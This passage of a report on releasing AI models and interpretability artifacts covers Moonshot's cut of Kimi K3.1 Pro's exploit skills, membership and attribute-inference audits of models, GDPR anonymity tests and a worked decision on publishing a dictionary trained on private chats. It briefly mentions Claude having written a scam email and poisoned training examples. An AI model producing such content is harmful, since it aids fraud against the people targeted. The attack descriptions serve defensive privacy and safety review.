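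Moonshot measured the effect with its own test, in which a model must try to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software. Constantin (2026) reports the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, cyberattack material included | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

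Removing the material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model kept about five sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3. The release looks less significant because DeepSeek's open model, which was already available, scored higher.

The timing of the removal may explain part of the difference from *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues filtered all of their models' training data, whereas Moonshot started from an already pretrained model. The kind of ability probably matters too. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise scientific knowledge because a model learns it from a small subset of documents. Exploiting software also depends on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

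Filtering may be even less effective at changing a model's general tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues cite experiments where removing toxic text from the training data sometimes made models less robust against attempts to get harmful output. Writing a scam email like Claude's requires no rare facts, so it would be hard to prevent by removing documents.

### What would count as a direct measurement?

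Few studies have directly measured the hazard from interpretability artifacts. Templeton and colleagues measured whether features change a model's output, but not whether releasing those features would help anyone cause harm. The tests of gpt-oss, the *Deep Ignorance* models and Kimi K3.1 Pro measured what whole models can do.

A direct measurement would compare what people can achieve with the artifact and without it. To test the example texts, biosecurity specialists could rate how much usable detail each passage contains and how hard it would be to find elsewhere. The passages from dangerous features would be mixed with random ones from the same corpus, and the specialists wouldn't know which were which. To test a map of features, two equally skilled teams could work on the same open model with the same time and budget, but only one would get the dictionary and its labels. Scoring both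 teams on harmless substitute questions like those in WMDP-Bio would avoid creating new dangers. If the team with the map did no better, that would be some evidence that publishing it is safe, although a more skilled team might still find a use for it.

The *Deep Ignorance* models would allow a simpler experiment on what a dangerous feature label indicates about a model's knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues released filtered and unfiltered versions, partly for interpretability research. Others could train an SAE on each. If a bioweapons feature appeared in both, it would show that a model can have the feature while knowing very little of the biology the filter was meant to remove.

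## What should be published openly, and what should be checked or restricted first?

Hospitals and statistics offices have long had to decide which results from confidential records they can release. Many now keep the records in trusted research environments, secure computer systems where approved researchers can analyse data but cannot take anything out until staff have checked it. When a researcher asks to take out a trained model, the staff face much the same decision as an AI company that wants to publish one.

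### How research environments check a model

Staff have well-established rules of thumb for ordinary statistics. Preen and Smith (2025), in *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*, translate three of them for machine learning:

- A regression needs at least ten more records than it has adjustable numbers. For a tree, staff can count the values that define its branches, and for a neural network its weights.
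- Every cell in a table must cover at least *k* people. In a tree, every leaf must.
- A table should not reveal something about everyone in a group, as a zero in a cell can. A model does this if it gives someone a near-zero probability for some class. Preen and Smith set the limit at *k* divided by the number of training records.

With *k* = 10, the limit for the hospital's nine-line rule list would be 10/7,944, or 0.13%. The lowest risk on the list is 0.88%, so the list passes that check. Many neural networks fail the first rule badly. For example, the classifier that Haim and colleagues attacked had about 4 million weights and only 500 training images.

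Policies differ widely. UK LLC, which holds linked data from long-running British health studies, lets no AI model in or out, under a policy last changed in May 2026 and still under review. The Health Informatics Centre (HIC) in Dundee considers requests. HIC's *Disclosure control of AI/ML models* describes checking whether the researchers understand and have documented the risks, then doing a technical review of the model. *How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes 28 steps from design to release and names the role responsible for each. It sorts projects into tiers by how likely an attack is and how much harm a leak would do.

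*Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) presents SACRO-ML, a free software package for such reviews. Part of it warns researchers before training if they choose risky settings, which are often the defaults. Each environment sets its own limits in a file that researchers can't edit.

The rest of the package attacks the finished model and writes a report for the staff. It includes Carlini and colleagues' membership attack and a worst-case version that learns from the model's outputs on the real training records. Another attack hides one value in a record, such as whether the patient smokes, and tries every possible value to see which makes the model most confident. If no value stands out, the attack gives no answer. SACRO-ML then calculates

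*risk ratio = share of training records guessed correctly / share of test records guessed correctly*

If the attack succeeds on 30% of training records and 20% of test records, the ratio is 1.5. The 20% reflects what the model has learned about patients in general, so only a ratio above 1 counts as a leak. Gorgé and colleagues' experiments on differentially private forests had no such control.

The version Smith and colleagues describe does not include a reconstruction attack, so its report would not show what DRAFT could recover from the counts in a random forest.

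### Finding risky trees without attacking them

Carlini and colleagues' attack typically needs 50 to 100 comparison models for each model under review. Preen and Smith looked for checks that need less computation and could filter out bad candidates before running the attack. They trained single trees, random forests and boosted trees on six mostly medical datasets, using about 73,600 combinations of data, model type and settings, and ran the full attack on each.

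Settings that were risky on one dataset tended to be risky on the others. Preen and Smith therefore used a dataset of 1,776 intensive-care patients to derive simple rules that predict which settings fall in the riskiest fifth, then tested the rules on the other five datasets.

| Model | Average accuracy | Risky settings caught | Flagged settings that were risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree | 91% | 86% to 98% | 68% to 77% |
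| Random forest | 95% | 87% to 95% | 80% to 87% |
| Boosted trees | 94% | 78% to 94% | 76% to 92% |

Calling every setting safe would be right 80% of the time, so the last two columns say more than the accuracy does.

One rule flags any forest that has more than about 35 trees, has more than three levels, and considers only some of the attributes at each split. Scikit-learn's standard forest meets all three conditions. Bagging makes reconstruction harder, but the rule applies with or without it, and another rule lists bagging among its conditions for high risk. A setting that helps against one attack may not help against another.

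Avoiding the flagged settings usually reduced accuracy only slightly. For forests on one dataset, it lowered the best model's AUC by 0.005 and the attack's AUC by 0.13.

After training, the rules of thumb from ordinary statistics provide a second quick check. A model that breaks a rule fails the check, but passing doesn't show that a model is safe to publish, because many models that broke none of the rules also leaked information about their training data.

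These results mostly concern average leakage. The attack identified significantly more training records than guessing would for only 451 combinations at a false-positive rate of 1%, and for only 97 at 0.1%. With so many tests at a 95% confidence level, chance alone could produce that many significant results. Small datasets may partly explain why so few were significant. If a test includes only 500 records from outside the training data, a false-positive rate of 0.1% allows no false positives, and it is hard to tell a real leak of one or two patients from a lucky guess.

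### When does the law treat a model as anonymous?

The GDPR, Europe's main data-protection law, applies only to personal data, so a developer can publish an anonymous model without meeting the law's conditions. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities that enforce the GDPR, explains how to judge whether a model is anonymous.

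The authorities must decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. A model qualifies if, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely that anyone could extract her data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, even by accident. The assessment covers all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model fine-tuned on recordings of a person to imitate her voice can never qualify. A public model may need tougher testing than one that only employees can access.

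The opinion still stands, but it relies on 2014 criteria for anonymity, which the EDPB is updating. The EDPB published the draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), in July. Berlin's data-protection authority helped lead the drafting and gave 30 October as the deadline for comments (Berliner Datenschutzbeauftragte, 2026). In *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) were still working from the draft in November and noted that it might change.

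Under the draft, the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. A hospital that can identify its patients holds personal data, but an independent institute that receives excerpts without names may not hold personal data. Almost anyone could receive published weights, so Brännvall and colleagues think the developer should consider the means that any recipient could reasonably use to identify people.

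Under the draft's three criteria, nobody should be able to isolate a person's record, link it to other data, or infer something about the person from it. The inference criterion matters most for models. Brännvall and colleagues explain that it compares what someone could infer from a model trained with a person's data and from one trained without it. Differential privacy and membership inference use the same comparison. A model can therefore meet the criterion even if it reveals facts about people in general, as in Dwork's example of the smoker.

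The draft doesn't explain how to design a test or how far to trust its result, and Brännvall and colleagues know of no authority that has said how small ε must be. In their example, a test that wrongly flags one record in a thousand will flag about one of 1,000 training records even if nothing leaks. It would flag four or more by chance about 2% of the time, so an auditor might reasonably treat four flags as a warning. But if the model exposed two people, the test would still flag fewer than four records about 75% of the time. The law requires the risk to be insignificant for every person, and such a test can't show that.

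In copyright cases, courts have split on whether a model contains the works it learned from. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German music rights society. It held that the model contained copies of song lyrics that ChatGPT could reproduce from simple prompts. A week earlier, in Getty Images v Stability AI, the High Court in London had ruled that an image generator was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs, because its weights did not store them. The rulings may conflict less than they seem, since the Munich case concerned text that the model had demonstrably memorised. The Munich ruling was open to appeal, and the London judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025.

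### The case for openness

Open release lets outsiders find training data that a developer did not disclose or that someone planted. Good evidence supports this, including the spam in GPT-4o's vocabulary and the poisoned examples that researchers detected in small fine-tuned models. But most of this evidence comes from tokenizers and weights rather than feature labels.

Outsiders can also show that something was in the data far more easily than that it wasn't, since membership tests can miss text that was included. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) adds that it is hard even to define what counts as in the training data. For example, if a model trained on reviews that together quote half a novel, people could reasonably disagree about whether the novel was included. Openness helps outsiders catch false statements about training data, but it can't replace a developer's own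 records.

Another argument for open publication is that it lets others check results, which interpretability research needs. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues) mentions two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right but couldn't be compared because their methods differed. To resolve such a conflict, researchers need the model, the code and the exact inputs, but the inputs can usually be public text. If a claim is about private text, for example that a feature detects suicidal messages from real users, reviewers need to see some of that text, but the public doesn't.

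Supporters of openness also argue that an artifact adds little once the weights are public. This is true of anything outsiders could compute from the weights and public data, but not of artifacts that draw on other information, such as example texts from private chats. Before publishing, a developer can ask whether a competent outsider with the weights and an internet connection could have made the same file.

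### The case for caution

A developer can't take back a published file. Suppose a hospital releases a model trained on patient records, and a patient later asks the hospital to erase her data. The hospital could retrain the model without her record, which is expensive if the model is large, or use a cheaper method that tries to remove the record's influence. Brännvall and colleagues note that the cheaper methods are hard to verify and that removing some records can leave others more exposed. Neither option changes the copies that people have already downloaded. A developer can shut down an online service, but people keep the answers it has already given them.

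Attacks also improve. The first membership attack on LIME's explanations failed, but a later one succeeded. Testing a model against an unusually well-equipped attacker leaves some margin for attackers with more data or computing power, but not for better attack methods. Differential privacy protects against future attacks, including those that use better methods.

The possibility of better attacks would, by itself, be a reason never to publish anything. It matters most for large artifacts, because a small decision tree without counts contains little that a future attack could extract.

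Many people whose data was used for training never agreed to its publication, but European law also lets a developer use personal data on the basis of a legitimate interest. The EDPB asks whether that interest is real and lawful, whether the developer could achieve the same aim less intrusively, and whether people's rights outweigh it, which depends partly on what they could reasonably expect. Someone who typed a question into a chatbot would hardly expect to find it on a public page about a feature for divorce. If an invented message would illustrate the feature equally well, the developer has a less intrusive option.

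People with unusual records often face the highest risk, which averages hide, so an audit should report results for the most vulnerable records separately.

*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) argues that membership attacks rarely disclose anything sensitive. An attacker can be sure of someone's confidential details only if the training data meets strict conditions. Otherwise, the person can plausibly deny them. The review also finds that attacks using reasonable resources are unreliable against accurate models that don't overfit.

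This is a good reason not to treat every membership score as a harm. But some medical datasets, such as one where every patient has the same disease, come close to meeting the conditions. The review also leaves generative models for future work, and Ilić and colleagues' attack was highly reliable against some fully fine-tuned language models.

Several releases from the same data can reveal more than any one of them, as dissimilar trees did, although a second, similar tree may reveal almost nothing new. With differential privacy, the ε values of these releases add up. Five dictionaries with ε = 1, one for each of five layers, have a combined ε of 5, which does not rule out a nearly perfect membership attack.

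### What interpretability researchers worry about

Safety researchers have debated whether to publish interpretability work, but mostly because of a danger other than revealing training data. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, asked whether findings about models' internals might help people build more powerful AI faster than they help make it safe. An insight might improve a model directly, inspire other improvements, or let engineers test changes more quickly.

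Hobbhahn and Chan knew of two papers on improving models whose authors confirmed that interpretability work had motivated them, but of very few other gains. They warned that this record might look reassuring only because the tools were still poor. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* defines interpretability more broadly and credits studies of attention, the mechanism that lets a language model relate tokens to one another, with numerous fundamental improvements. It presents these improvements as evidence that the research is useful, but for Hobbhahn and Chan they could be a drawback.

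They advise judging each project by how much it helps safety and how much it could advance capabilities. They would first show the riskiest findings to a few trusted people and publish the rest widely. Basic insights into how networks work carry the most risk. Methods for detecting something inside a model carry less, and another example of a known kind of circuit carries very little.

The researchers invited to comment disagreed about what to publish. One thought publishing almost everything was clearly good. Stephen Casper argued that work too dangerous to publish is often better left undone. Neel Nanda cared more about which research people choose to do, and opposed secrecy because the field still has so much to learn. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute ideally wanted a large community to share findings internally and keep them from everyone else.

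Hobbhahn and Chan also list some lesser harms. For example, developers might train their models to pass published safety tests. They do not list exposure of training data, and adding it changes which releases need care.

| Release | Capabilities risk | Data risk |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of how networks store features | Highest | None, if the examples are public |
| Method for detecting deception in a model | Lower | Depends on the texts used to build it |
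| Another circuit in a well-studied model | Very low | Usually limited to the prompts shown |
| Feature dictionary with examples from private chats | Probably low | Highest |

A routine dictionary release would probably pass Hobbhahn and Chan's test easily, yet it could expose thousands of people's data. A new theory might deserve months of thought about its effect on AI progress even if it puts nobody's data at risk.

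The remedies differ too. If the example texts are the problem, the developer can replace them and still publish the idea in full, but removing them won't help if the idea itself is dangerous. Sharing a draft with only a few trusted colleagues limits the spread of an idea, but it still exposes any private messages in the draft to those colleagues.

### What each precaution costs

| Precaution | Main cost | What it reduces | What remains |
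|---|---|---|---|
| Remove counts from trees and forests | Possibly some accuracy, and less for auditors to check | Reconstruction methods that need counts | Membership inference, and what the tests and predictions reveal |
| Use public or synthetic examples | Work to find or write them, and a weaker match for some features | Word-for-word disclosure | Leakage through weights, labels and statistics |
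| Audit by attack | Dozens of comparison models | Leaks that known attacks can find | Better attacks, and leaks too small for the test to detect |
| Train with differential privacy | Accuracy, which varies greatly by task | Any attack on single records, within the limit set by ε | Facts about groups and the data mix |
| Admit vetted researchers only | Staff, delays and fewer critics | Uncontrolled copying | Misuse by insiders, and whatever leaves in published results |

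Developers should delete counts and replace example texts by default, because these precautions take little work and don't require retraining. But substitute texts may be misleading if people write them to fit the label they expect. The developer should run each one through the model to confirm that it activates the feature, and include some weak activations as well as the strongest.

An attack audit takes more resources than screening, so it makes sense to screen models first. Preen and Smith's rules can screen tree-based models before training, but their measures for neural networks are less dependable. Brännvall and colleagues want developers to validate each attack on cases where they already know what leaks. One way is to plant invented records in the training data and see whether the attack finds them. Brännvall and colleagues also want someone other than the person deciding on the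 release to run the attacks.

Differential privacy is the only precaution in the table backed by a proof, but its effect on accuracy is the least predictable. It barely reduced the accuracy of some pretrained image networks but made boosted trees on diabetes data nearly useless. A developer who chooses a large ε to preserve accuracy still needs an audit.

Vetted access works well when only a few easily identified people need an artifact. It is a poor way to find surprises, because nobody knows in advance who will notice, for example, a strange Chinese phrase in a model's vocabulary. It also lets a company choose its own critics unless an independent body approves the applicants.

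These precautions address leaks of information about people and training data. A developer worried about leaking a protocol for making a toxin has better options, such as filtering the protocol out of the data before training.

### A worked decision: a dictionary trained on user chats

Suppose a company has published the weights of a chat model and trained an SAE on a million private chats from 200,000 users. Safety researchers want the SAE because it may have features for things people rarely say in public, such as plans to harm themselves. The company could release the SAE's weights, labels, feature densities and example texts.

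A developer that has trained an SAE on private chats should first find out whether it needs those chats. It can train another SAE of the same size on public chats, as Goodfire and Google did, and compare how well the two reconstruct activations from new conversations. It should also check whether the features that matter for safety appear in both. Because two SAEs trained on the same data can differ by chance, the developer should train several of each before concluding that the public version lacks a feature.

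If the public version is nearly as good, the company should publish that one, with examples. Anyone with the model's weights could have made it, so publishing it leaks almost nothing more. Its existence would also make it hard to argue under the GDPR that publishing the private version was necessary. The company should still remove names from the examples, since real people wrote the public chats too.

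Now suppose the public version misses several features for self-harm. The company can separate the private dictionary into parts and deal with each one:

1. Withhold the example texts. Write substitutes, run them through the model, and publish those that activate the right feature.
2. Create new labels from the substitutes, because the old ones may repeat names from the chats. Don't send the originals to another company's model for labelling.
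3. Publish densities only in rounded form, and only for features that at least ten users activated. Count users rather than tokens, since one person may repeat the same phrase hundreds of times.
4. Consider deleting features that fewer than ten users activated, because their directions may reflect those few people's messages.

The SAE's weights are the hardest part, because few people have tested what they leak. The company could train 64 comparison SAEs, each on the chats of a random half of its users, and use them to try to tell which users' chats the real SAE was trained on. It should also run the test on a small SAE trained for hundreds of passes over a few invented chats, to check that the test can detect a leak. If the test finds nothing there, it is probably too weak, and finding nothing in the real SAE would mean little.

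Suppose the test works on the invented chats and then identifies none of 3,000 randomly chosen users. A standard rule for zero successes divides 3 by the number of trials, so the company can be 95% confident that the attack would identify at most about 0.1% of users. That could still be 200 of the 200,000 users, so the company should also test users with unusual chats.

Training the SAE with differential privacy would protect even against attacks not yet invented, but only if the guarantee covers all of a user's chats together. If it covers each chat separately with ε = 0.1, the guarantee for someone with 50 chats weakens to ε = 5. A strong guarantee for each user would probably degrade the rarest features most, because they depend on few people's chats. Those may be the features the researchers wanted.

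On this evidence, the company should publish the public-chat dictionary and offer the private one only to vetted researchers. They could work on the company's machines, with staff reviewing what they take out, as in a trusted research environment. An independent group should choose the researchers, and some of them should try to extract the chats. If serious attempts fail for a year or two, the company would have better grounds for publishing the private dictionary's weights without the original chats. Until then, outsiders would have slightly poorer tools for studying self-harm conversations. The company can reverse that real loss later, but it could never retrieve a user's messages from a public file.

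The decision would be different for a closed model. Safety researchers could do little with the SAE's weights unless they also had supervised access to the model. The company could still publish labels and synthetic examples to show which features it had found, but outsiders could not verify that the features work as described.
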